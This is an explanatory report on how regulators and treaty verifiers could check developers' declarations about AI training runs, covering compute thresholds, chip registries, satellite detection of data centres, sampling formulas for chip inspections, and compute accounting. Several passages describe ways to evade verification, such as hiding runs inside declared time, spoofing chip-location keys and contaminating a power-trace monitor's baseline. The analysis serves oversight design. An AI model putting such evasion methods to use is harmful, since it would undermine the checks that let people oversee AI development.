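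A 30% margin is reasonable for measurement error but too small to cover differences in what developers count. Including the synthetic data raised the hypothetical total by two thirds with no measurement error. A declaration should therefore state which stages and kinds of computation the total covers, which formula the developer used for each, the number format, and where the utilisation figure came from. A treaty could shorten the declaration by imposing one set of rules on all developers. Those rules would need periodic revision, since Erben and colleagues expect any fixed definition to encourage designs that comply technically while defeating its purpose.

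### What the total shows about the model

Once the counting method is clear, a verifier can compare the total with a threshold. The imaginary run's total is six times the European threshold and 60% of California's. Legislators ultimately want to know how capable the model might be, but compute is becoming a worse guide to that.

Compute was a reasonable choice because developers can estimate it before training begins, and larger runs have generally produced better models. Erben and colleagues present data on 231 language models, and those trained with more compute tended to predict text better. The relationship is weaker for individual skills. In one experiment they describe, extra training that used about 2% of the original compute raised a small model's score on a set of maths problems from 45% to 68%.

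Better training methods weaken the relationship further, because they get more out of the same number of operations. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) studied figures for 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In those figures, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The chart of these figures plots loss against release date, so it does not show how much of the acceleration came from larger runs.

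Anthropic then gave some evidence that large gains do not require enormous training runs. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. They included models that had advanced the state of the art, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement. McCandlish attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms rather than more compute alone, and added that as AI does more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs don't grow much.

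*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a clarification that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, so it does not seem to be low because the developer left out the later stages of training. Neither account mentions whether the figure includes synthetic data or the training of teacher models, so it is hard to compare with other companies' totals.

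If California counts in the same way, most of those Claude models are not "frontier models" under its law. McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models, and said the July hack of Hugging Face escaped regulation for this reason. The hack may not be the best example. The broadcaster KQED reported that the OpenAI models behind it included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that the company had not yet released. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so only OpenAI could confirm that these models used less than 10^26 FLOP. California's lighter rules for unreleased models might also explain why the law did not apply.

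### The dispute over thresholds

Anthropic described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported the Californian law. Since June 2026, it has recommended 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal more credible, although the claim about efficiency also promotes the company.

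David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP four days before McCandlish's statement. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that this is about one-hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would burden smaller developers, while rich companies could easily absorb the cost.

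McCandlish's figures weaken the first half of that argument. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than ten times the proposed threshold, so the threshold is not as far below the leading models as Sacks suggested. The worry about small companies is more persuasive. With the chips in the imaginary run, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a start-up could raise that much. Limiting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic suggests, would answer much of this objection, and California already uses annual revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

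In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and feared that the lower figure would cover too many. Their projections of how many models would pass 10^25 by various dates in 2025 and 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. They also warned that the threshold would have to come down if efficiency improved faster than training runs grew, which seems to be what McCandlish reported a year later.

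One option they considered was a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest known run. With Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 and just cover the imaginary run. But it would rise whenever somebody trained a larger model, even if other developers were matching earlier leading models with less compute. It would also give the largest developers a reason to disclose selectively.

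Smaller training runs are a concern for international agreements because they are easier to hide. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for proposals that rely on verifying compute. Some of these proposals would let everyone share better algorithms, assuming that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If the size needed for dangerous use keeps shrinking, more of these clusters will escape inspection. Another commenter on the same post concluded that a pause in AI development could not last as long as its supporters had hoped.

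Vladimir Nesov was less pessimistic in his reply. McCandlish had described only most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov supposed that Claude Fable 5.0 had needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods cut the requirement to a third. Matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and a stronger model would take more. Although these numbers are guesses, the reasoning holds, and a compute limit can still work if the capabilities that worry people most continue to need large runs.

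The problem is also worse for high thresholds than for low ones. The draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, so a model that falls below California's threshold could still be far over the treaty's limit. Under the treaty, the difficulty would be finding secret runs, because the 50,000 chips in the example could perform 10^24 FLOP in only about 14 hours.

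California is considering rules that depend less on the size of a run, ahead of the first annual review of its frontier-model definition. Its November 2026 recommendations include minimum standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to limit AI that designs its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of individual runs. Capability measures have gaps too. Pretraining loss, for example, takes no account of reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Compute remains useful for deciding which developers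 to examine first, because a regulator can have the figure before there is a model to test.

### What the total gives away

At $2 per chip-hour, the 42 million chip-hours in the imaginary run would cost $84 million. A competitor who knew only the compute total and the type of chip would have to guess the utilisation. Anything from 20% to 60% is plausible, so the competitor's cost estimate would range from about $56 million to $167 million. It would cover only the final run, not failed experiments or salaries.

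Efficiency is probably the more valuable secret. If two companies' models perform equally well but one took a third of the compute, the other company learns that a better method exists and roughly how much compute it saves. It does not learn what the method is, but it knows that one is worth looking for. Published loss figures make the comparison more precise, because they show how well a model predicted text before reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepting that releasing such figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic released its own loss curve on the day of McCandlish's statement, so its rivals now have both kinds of information.

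A compute total alone does not reveal the size of the model. A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens would have the same total as the one in the example. Outsiders can narrow the possibilities with other evidence, though. Nesov combined McCandlish's figure with estimates of what Anthropic earns from running its models and of how much data a model of a given size needs. Nesov then lowered an earlier guess for the Claude Opus 4 models from 650 billion active parameters to about 450 billion, and the hardware estimate from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000. At Nesov's assumed 60 tokens per parameter, 450 billion parameters would mean 27 trillion tokens and about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

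All of that followed from an upper limit that applied to most of a year's models. An exact total for each model would have allowed much better guesses. AI companies generally keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them has a downside for Anthropic, but considered the subject too important for the company to stay silent.

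## What do the hardware and its location add?

A declaration that identifies the hardware gives the verifier something to count, photograph or look up, which a compute total alone does not. The chips still exist after the training run ends. They sit in a building, carry serial numbers and use a lot of electricity, and people other than the developer hold records of all this.

### From one line to a full inventory

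For the imaginary run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer could write "50,000 H100 chips in Ohio", or supply 50,000 serial numbers, a street address and a plan of the network. The table lists the possible sub-entries, the evidence for each, and who would normally know the facts if the developer rented the chips from a cloud company.

| Sub-entry | What a verifier can compare it with | Who knows it when the chips are rented |
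|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips | A count on site; power and cooling capacity; sales records | Both |
| Serial numbers | Spot checks of individual chips; sales and export records | Cloud company |
| Owner, operator and user | Sales records, building permits, rental contracts | Both |
| Site | A visit; satellite images; signal delays | Cloud company |
| Network links | Inspection of cables and switches | Mostly the cloud company |
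| Power supply | Electricity records; permits; images of generators and substations | Cloud company and electricity supplier |

The number of chips can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 contains two B200 processors, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 processors or 100,000. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the size of data centres, also warns that Nvidia's data sheets normally give speeds "with sparsity", which are double the speeds that apply to most uses. A verifier who made both mistakes could overestimate a cluster's computing power by a factor of four. The entry should name the exact model, define what counts as one chip and give the speed without sparsity.

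Network links determine whether many chips can work as one machine. An H100 exchanges data with other chips at up to 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 64 for a high-end gaming card. A data centre's address doesn't show whether its chips are linked, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre whether or not cables connect them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using slow links as a safeguard. An owner could connect 128 chips closely to each other but give the group only enough outside bandwidth to answer users' questions, which would make the group very inefficient for a large training run. Inspectors can see the cables when they visit, but how they could later confirm the layout during a run is still an open problem.

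### Tracing chips through sales records

Serial numbers are useful because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI treaties, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that an international consortium track every chip from the factory to its first owner, then keep a directory that owners update when they resell or scrap a chip. A verifier could look up each declared number and require an explanation if the directory lists another owner or if two developers declare the same chip for the same weeks.

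Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. Baker and colleagues consider a list of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary, because owners could declare whole clusters.

No complete registry of AI chips exists yet. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Smuggling also makes the existing records unreliable. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The manufacturer's sales records would presumably still show the original buyers of those chips.

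A chip can also provide evidence of its location. In a method that MIRI describes, the chip exchanges signals with several servers, and the delays show roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because someone who extracted it could have another machine answer from the permitted place.

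Such checks may soon be common for export control. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require them for advanced chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalls that Nvidia's representatives privately agreed they could do the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia has since said it will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December. A treaty verifier could use records from these checks to check a declared location, if Nvidia or its government agreed to share them.

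### What a site shows from outside

A large AI data centre is fairly easy to recognise from above. Epoch AI looks for cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and from that works out how much power the computers inside could use. Dividing that by the power each chip needs gives the approximate number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two large fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit.

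Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects the power figure to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 MW, so the 50,000 chips in the imaginary run would need about 50 MW. An outside estimate would usually fall between 36 and 70 MW. That range is narrow enough to challenge a developer who declared 50,000 chips at a site with power for 150,000, but too wide to reveal an extra 10,000.

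The method can also fail outright. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI initially mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts (GW). Including the type of cooling in a declaration would prevent that kind of error and take the developer almost no effort.

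Satellite images are especially useful to a rival state because they don't require permission. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 MW, based on images, company disclosures and what is known about Huawei's chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. When the database began, its 13 American sites held about 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

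Images show how much power a site could use, while an electricity meter records how much it did use. The verifier can use the declared power source to find that record. For example, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that DTE Energy will supply all the power for a planned campus in Saline Township, Michigan. A site that runs its own gas turbines may have no outside electricity supplier, so the verifier would have to use its fuel purchase records instead. Electricity records are much better for checking a declared site than for finding a hidden one, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use large, steady amounts of power.

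Hidden sites become much harder to find below about 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 of the chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may do better. But they would also have to find sites that owners had deliberately hidden, and the test included none of these.

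Treaty researchers take seriously the possibility that a large run could be split among 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, each drawing about 5 MW. Sites that small are a good reason to track chips from the factory as well as look for buildings, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends. A secret site may also be easier to detect during construction than once it is finished. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a finished data centre on the seabed would be hard to detect. But its builder would need one of the few suppliers of suitable pressure vessels and a cable-laying ship, whose movements others can track.

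### Why inspecting a small sample is enough

Checking every chip in a cluster of 100,000 would take a lot of work. Shavit showed that a verifier can catch large runs by inspecting a small random sample, because a large run has to use many chips. The verifier picks serial numbers from the directory. An inspector then confirms that the owner still has those chips, reads their logs and looks for signs of tampering, either on site or after the owner sends the servers to a neutral location.

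Inspectors can check a declaration against a chip only if the chip keeps some evidence of what it did. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random times, once every ten days on average, and that inspectors can match the fingerprint to the developer's training records.

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP over 30 days. At 10^15 operations a second, a chip performs 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day. The run therefore needs about 116,000 chip-days, or nearly 3,900 chips for the whole 30 days, just under 4% of the company's stock. About 95% of those chips will have saved at least one fingerprint by the end, so a randomly chosen chip has a 3.7% chance of exposing the run. The chance that 62 randomly chosen chips all fail to expose it is 0.963^62, or just under 10%, so inspecting 62 chips a month gives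 a 90% chance of catching the run.

The general formula is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

where q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period, and Tₘ is the length of that period in days.
- p is the desired probability of catching the run, here 0.9.
- q is the chance that one randomly chosen chip exposes it.
- H is the size of the run in FLOP, and T is its length in days.
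- a is the number of operations a chip performs in a day, and C is the number of chips the company owns.
- f is the average number of fingerprints a chip saves each day, here 0.1.

The run needs H ÷ (a × T) chips, and dividing that number by C gives their share of the stock. The bracket with the exponential is the chance that a chip has saved at least one fingerprint during the period. The ratio of logarithms is the number of chips inspectors must check before the chance of missing the run every time falls to 1 − p. The factor Tₘ ÷ T spreads the inspections over a run that lasts several periods.

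For 100,000 chips, Shavit gives 771 inspections a year as the total needed to catch a run of about 10^25 FLOP, and 60 for a run of about 1.3 × 10^26. The larger run would occupy roughly half the chips, so random inspections would soon find one of them. Both figures are slightly cautious, since the formula gives about 758 and 45.

A developer that cheats gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Each inspection is less likely to find one of those chips, but the verifier has more months to look, so the chance of escaping rises by less than 5%. A more important limitation is that the guarantee covers only runs of at least 2 × H, because a fingerprint saved early in a run can't prove that the developer went on to reach the limit. To catch runs that exceed 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would have to set H to half that and inspect about twice as many chips.

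Inspectors can check the inventory by sampling, even if the chips keep no logs. If a company has secretly moved 5,000 of its 100,000 declared chips elsewhere, inspectors who ask to see 45 random serial numbers have a 90% chance of picking at least one missing chip. This check can confirm where the chips are on that day, but not what they computed.

### What today's chips and clusters change

For a run of fixed size, the number of inspections grows with the speed and number of the company's chips. Shavit used the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI believes that most leading runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which would double the speed and therefore the inspections. But the calculation also assumes that chips constantly run at full speed. At 40% utilisation, an H100 using 8-bit arithmetic performs about 0.8 × 10^15 operations a second, so the two corrections nearly cancel out. Newer,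 faster chips will still increase the number of inspections.

Clusters have also grown. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that site at the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, and the Michigan campus could reach 2.9 million by the end of 2028. For a company with a million H100s, catching a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known, would take only about 140 inspections a year. Catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 7,700, and enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP would take around 76,000. Sampling therefore requires few inspections for the largest runs, but would require many more if better algorithms made much smaller runs dangerous.

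Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world for runs of 10^25 FLOP. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, verifiers would need to make about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, they would need 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. Under the same assumptions, today's 20.2 million chips would require about 470, which is still a small organisation by international standards.

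The formula requires inspectors to draw chips from across the entire stock, so they can't save time by checking a whole rack at once. Some of Nvidia's racks now hold 72 processors, but the chips in a rack usually work on the same job, so checking all 72 provides little more evidence about the company's other jobs than checking one.

The logs are a bigger obstacle because many chips in use lack the security features that trustworthy logging requires. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Until chips can log reliably, a treaty would need more intrusive checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes continuous on-site verification of declared clusters. If that could not rule out forbidden uses, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

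### Runs on several sites and on rented chips

A run may use chips at several sites, so a declaration should give each site's chip count, owner and address, and describe the links between the sites. Sampling still works if the directory covers all the sites, but it works less well if the verifier inspects only one of several companies that have pooled their chips. Suppose ten companies with 100,000 chips each contribute 386 to the 10^25 FLOP run. Inspecting 62 chips at one company gives only a 20% chance of finding the run, but inspecting 62 at each of the ten brings it back to 90%. Shavit therefore suggests treating all owners as one large pool, particularly where a government could force its companies to cooperate.

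When a developer rents chips, it and the cloud company hold different information about the training run. The cloud company knows the chips' serial numbers, which building they are in and how many chip-hours it has billed. The developer knows which model it trained but may know only the region where the chips are. Rental deals tend to be secret, so outsiders often don't know who the customer is or what share of the site it uses. Even for Google's own site in Omaha, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user only speculatively.

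Baker and colleagues would require declarations from both owners and users of the hardware. In practice, the cloud company could declare the hardware and the developer could declare the run, with a shared contract number so that the verifier can match them. Requiring two declarations also makes lying harder, because a developer would need the cloud company's help to hide half its chips. If a customer breaks the rules, the cloud company should be able to notice before an international verifier does. Whether it reports the customer would then be some evidence of whether it was involved.

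### The cost of disclosing hardware and location

Baker and colleagues worry less about lists of hardware than about declarations of how it is used. They suggest that deterrence and shielding would reduce the danger of a military attack on the sites that house the hardware, and they cite the exchange of nuclear base locations between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent.

That precedent is only partly reassuring. Both countries also had nuclear weapons on submarines at sea, so neither could disarm the other by destroying the bases. A country with most of its computing power in a few large data centres has no such reserve. The data centres would also be hard to shield when their cooling units, generators and transformers stand in the open.

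Leaving the address out of a declaration wouldn't hide a site that anyone can photograph from space. Belfield makes this argument about 1 GW clusters, whose gas turbines or connections to nearby power plants are often visible too. Belfield also expects it to become increasingly obvious where a leading run takes place, arguing that a cluster of that size makes economic sense only for training. This second claim is weaker, because OpenAI's Stargate programme alone has seven American sites, existing or planned, and a satellite can't show which of them is training a new model and which is serving customers. If a declaration connected a particular run to a building, a saboteur or hacker would know where and when to concentrate their efforts. If publishing the full details increased this risk, Belfield would give them only to trusted recipients such as the home government.

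Competitors can already estimate much of the cost structure that companies worry they would reveal by declaring their number of chips and power source. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based analysis to companies. It is harder to find out what a developer pays for rented chips, or its share of a site with several customers. A verifier needs the share to check the number of chips, but does not need the price.

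Small sites are the difficult case. A satellite would probably not identify a 5 MW building as an AI data centre, so declaring the address gives the verifier a secret it could hardly have discovered otherwise. The signal-delay method offers a compromise, since it can confirm the country or region without revealing the building. This would be enough to check an export rule, but inspectors who want to see a particular chip still need the address.

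## What do start and end dates let a verifier check?

A developer can find a training run's start and end dates in its own logs and state them in one line. With the two dates, a verifier knows which weeks of electricity, network and chip records to examine, and how much of the chips' time the run does not account for. The imaginary run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP kept 50,000 chips busy for 35 days, less than a tenth of a year, and the chips were presumably used for something else during the rest of the year.

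### What counts as the start and the end

Suppose the developer began that run on 1 March, lost ten days to a cooling fault, restarted from the last checkpoint and finished on 14 April. The dates span 45 days, but the chips trained for only 35. A verifier who knew the dates but not about the pause would calculate a utilisation of 31%. That is within the usual range of 20% to 60%, so the verifier would have no reason to suspect a gap. In ten days at their normal 40%, the chips could perform another 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a second model above the European threshold. A declaration therefore has to list long pauses and what the chips did during them.

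Restarts can also waste work. If training goes wrong, the developer may return to an earlier checkpoint and discard, for example, three days of progress. The discarded work doesn't contribute to the final weights, but the chips still used power, so an account that omits those days won't match the electricity meter readings.

Later training stages make the end date ambiguous. Pre-training might finish in April and reinforcement learning in July, on different chips. Another company might then train the model further. Erben and colleagues suggest that this company notify the regulator once it is reasonably certain that the original training plus its own will pass the threshold. The regulator may get little notice, because post-training needs no new architecture and sometimes fewer preliminary experiments. If a developer updates a model continuously, they suggest that it notify the regulator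 when it commits to a training regime it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

The table lists suggested dates to declare for each stage. The first row is based on what Erben and colleagues think a developer can supply just before training.

| Stage | Dates to declare |
|---|---|
| Before the run | Shortest and longest planned duration; milestones; expected completion |
| Pre-training | First and last update to the weights; pauses of more than a day; discarded stretches |
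| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Start and end of each stage; periods when separate chips generated attempts |
| Synthetic data | Period of generation, if the compute total includes it |
| Continuous updates | First and last day of each reporting period; date of each version put into use |
| Testing | Date when the developer fixed the weights; periods reserved for testers |

The one-day limit on pauses is arbitrary, but without some limit a developer would have to report every brief hardware failure. A strict treaty would need a shorter limit, since these chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours.

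### Matching the dates with other records

At about 1 kilowatt per chip, the imaginary run would use 42 gigawatt-hours of electricity. An annual bill would combine this with the site's other electricity use, but hourly meter readings would show the load rise on 1 March, drop during the cooling fault and drop again in April. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could work out chip-hours from the energy used during training and compare the result with the developer's own estimates, if the energy data are detailed enough. If the chips also save fingerprints of the weights in their memory, a verifier can use the dates to tell which model each fingerprint should match.

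A developer who declares too short a run risks being caught, because the chips will still be drawing power after the declared end date. Declaring too long a run is safer. The developer in the example could claim 45 days of slow training with no fault, and use ten of those days for a secret model. The chips would look busy throughout, as the verifier expected. To catch this, the verifier has to check whether the declared work needed that much time.

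It also has to decide what to do about the other 320 days. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any rule on AI development requires an account of all the company's computing. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to slow down. A rule on individual runs needs this account to show that there are no secret runs. A rule that delays the internal use of a new model needs it because auditors have to know which models all the internal jobs are using.

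Lifland also argues that delaying training runs without slowing research would create a "software overhang", in which better algorithms accumulate unused. Other countries might steal them, and the next approved run could bring a sudden jump in capability. This gives people who want a slowdown a reason to monitor research. The argument matters less to a government that only wants to know which large models exist.

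### How compute accounting works

Compute accounting tests whether the declared work fills the time available. The verifier measures how long the chips were active, for instance with a meter on the power supply to each server. It then calculates how many chip-hours each declared workload should have taken and compares the sum with the measured total. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

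In the simplest, the verifier assumes that the developer ran everything efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best achievable utilisation)

The hypothetical run used 42 million chip-hours. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. If the best achievable utilisation is 40%, the declared 6 × 10^25 FLOP account for 41.7 million chip-hours, nearly the whole total.

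The answer depends heavily on the assumed 40% utilisation. If the verifier assumes 50% instead, the run accounts for only 33 million chip-hours, and an honest developer appears to have hidden nearly 9 million. If the verifier assumes 40% but the developer has secretly reached 50%, the declared run finishes early, leaving time for another 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues estimate that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. A verifier could narrow this range by studying similar clusters or modelling the workload, but Baker and colleagues expect significant error to remain. They also suggest helping honest developers reach the assumed efficiency, which would mean transferring technology to a rival.

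In the second method, the verifier estimates the number of operations by multiplying the energy the chips used by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. But the number per unit of energy changes with the number format, the amount of data the chips move, their clock speed and how well the site cools them. Meta found that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

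Recomputation complicates this method further, because it could raise the imaginary run's total from 6 × 10^25 FLOP to 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the verifier allows for that, a developer that avoids recomputation can hide 2 × 10^25 FLOP of other work. Otherwise, developers have to give up recomputation, and Baker and colleagues say that would make training much less efficient.

In the third method, the verifier compares the detailed pattern of each chip's power use or data traffic with the pattern the declared work should produce, and counts only the chip-hours that match. It can learn the expected pattern by running the same work on its own chips, but a manufacturer loyal to the other side could have built those chips to mislead it. A cheater might also manage to fit the declared work into fewer hours while keeping the pattern.

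All three methods need a separate check that the declared work took place, because a dishonest developer can also inflate the list. It could declare the same job twice under different names, or submit code padded with pointless operations that it never ran. Baker and colleagues propose looking for near-duplicates to catch repeated jobs, and consider padded code harder to detect.

Some of the work may be unrelated to AI, such as physics simulations, which can run on the same chips but aren't covered by the formula for training compute. The owner could move such work to ordinary processors or let the verifier rerun parts of a simulation. If the work isn't secret, the owner could show the verifier the code.

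### What power meters and network taps can measure

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of the pattern-matching method on an Nvidia H200 chip. A probe clamped to the chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities, which were idling and two phases of inference, and used it to flag anything that looked different. The verifier therefore didn't need to predict how someone might disguise training.

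The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In one test, bursts of training alternated with declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if it held, 50,000 chips would produce about 136,000 false alarms a day. A verifier would have to look for suspicious patterns across many chips instead of investigating each alarm.

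The main weakness is the recording of permitted work, which the verifier makes on the developer's own machines. If the recording accidentally omits an activity, the monitor raises constant alarms, which makes the mistake obvious. Secret training during the recording is more dangerous. Kimpson used 340 five-second stretches of declared work to set the alarm threshold, and adding 18 stretches of training stopped the monitor from detecting one of the disguised runs. The monitor still raised no alarms on permitted work and still detected undisguised training, so testing it with a known example would not have revealed the problem.

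The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about a thousandth of the active parameters in the imaginary run. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adjusts the disguise to defeat it. A large run also produces different patterns from a one-chip run, because its thousands of chips exchange data.

Network taps would record that exchange. A tap is a device on a cable or switch that copies some of the data passing through. It could capture the instructions and data a chip received, whereas a power meter indicates how hard the chip is working. The verifier could then repeat a random sample of the instructions on chips that both sides trust and check whether the results match.

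Baker and colleagues see serious obstacles. The fastest links between chips carry about a terabyte a second, and some are proprietary or built into the same package as the chip, so tapping them would mean redesigning the hardware. Links between servers are easier to reach and carry about a tenth as much, but a tap there misses activity inside each server. Even that tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it could store only samples. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the verifier also needs the keys. Nobody has yet solved the central problem of proving from such samples that a cluster ran the declared code and nothing else.

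Precise measurement might also require a meter or tap for every chip, which means millions of devices. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. The devices have to be hard to bypass, and inspectors would still have to look for hidden power cables, unmetered generators and undeclared data connections.

Baker and colleagues conclude that such external devices suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. They expect the devices to be more suitable in the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms and larger clusters make that small share dangerous.

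People disagree about how soon any of this could work, partly because they expect different levels of precision. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of computing among what a verifier could check today or in the near future. Harack and colleagues think data-centre checks could be possible within a few years if states install purpose-built monitoring hardware and set up a data centre that both sides have verified. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, considers the technical tools unready in the review *Recent work on AI workload verification*. On that view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, which could reopen once better tools were available.

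### A log of everything the chips do

Companies could start keeping better records of their chip use without waiting for new hardware. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log every job on its chips. Each entry would give the chip-hours, chip type and time window, along with other details depending on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who ran it | Model and data | Links to other work |
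|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started; any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's account or access key | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Internal access key | Model, tokens, transcript | Research jobs it launched; whether the output feeds into training |
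| Monitoring for misuse | Owner of the job | Model, tokens, transcript | The work it monitors |

The log would omit transcripts that the company has promised not to retain. The company would convert the chip-hours to a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to separate work that makes models more capable from work that doesn't. It would also estimate idle time, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use. In an illustrative breakdown, 64% of the computing goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle. The remaining 10% covers misuse monitoring, other research and customer traffic that the company later trains on.

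The company would publish the breakdown regularly, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, the conversion rates it used between chips, and an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random with odds proportional to the computing each used. An outside auditor would check the disclosure, and the company would have to list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to carry legal liability, initially as part of the safety framework that California already requires and later in financial reports or under a dedicated rule.

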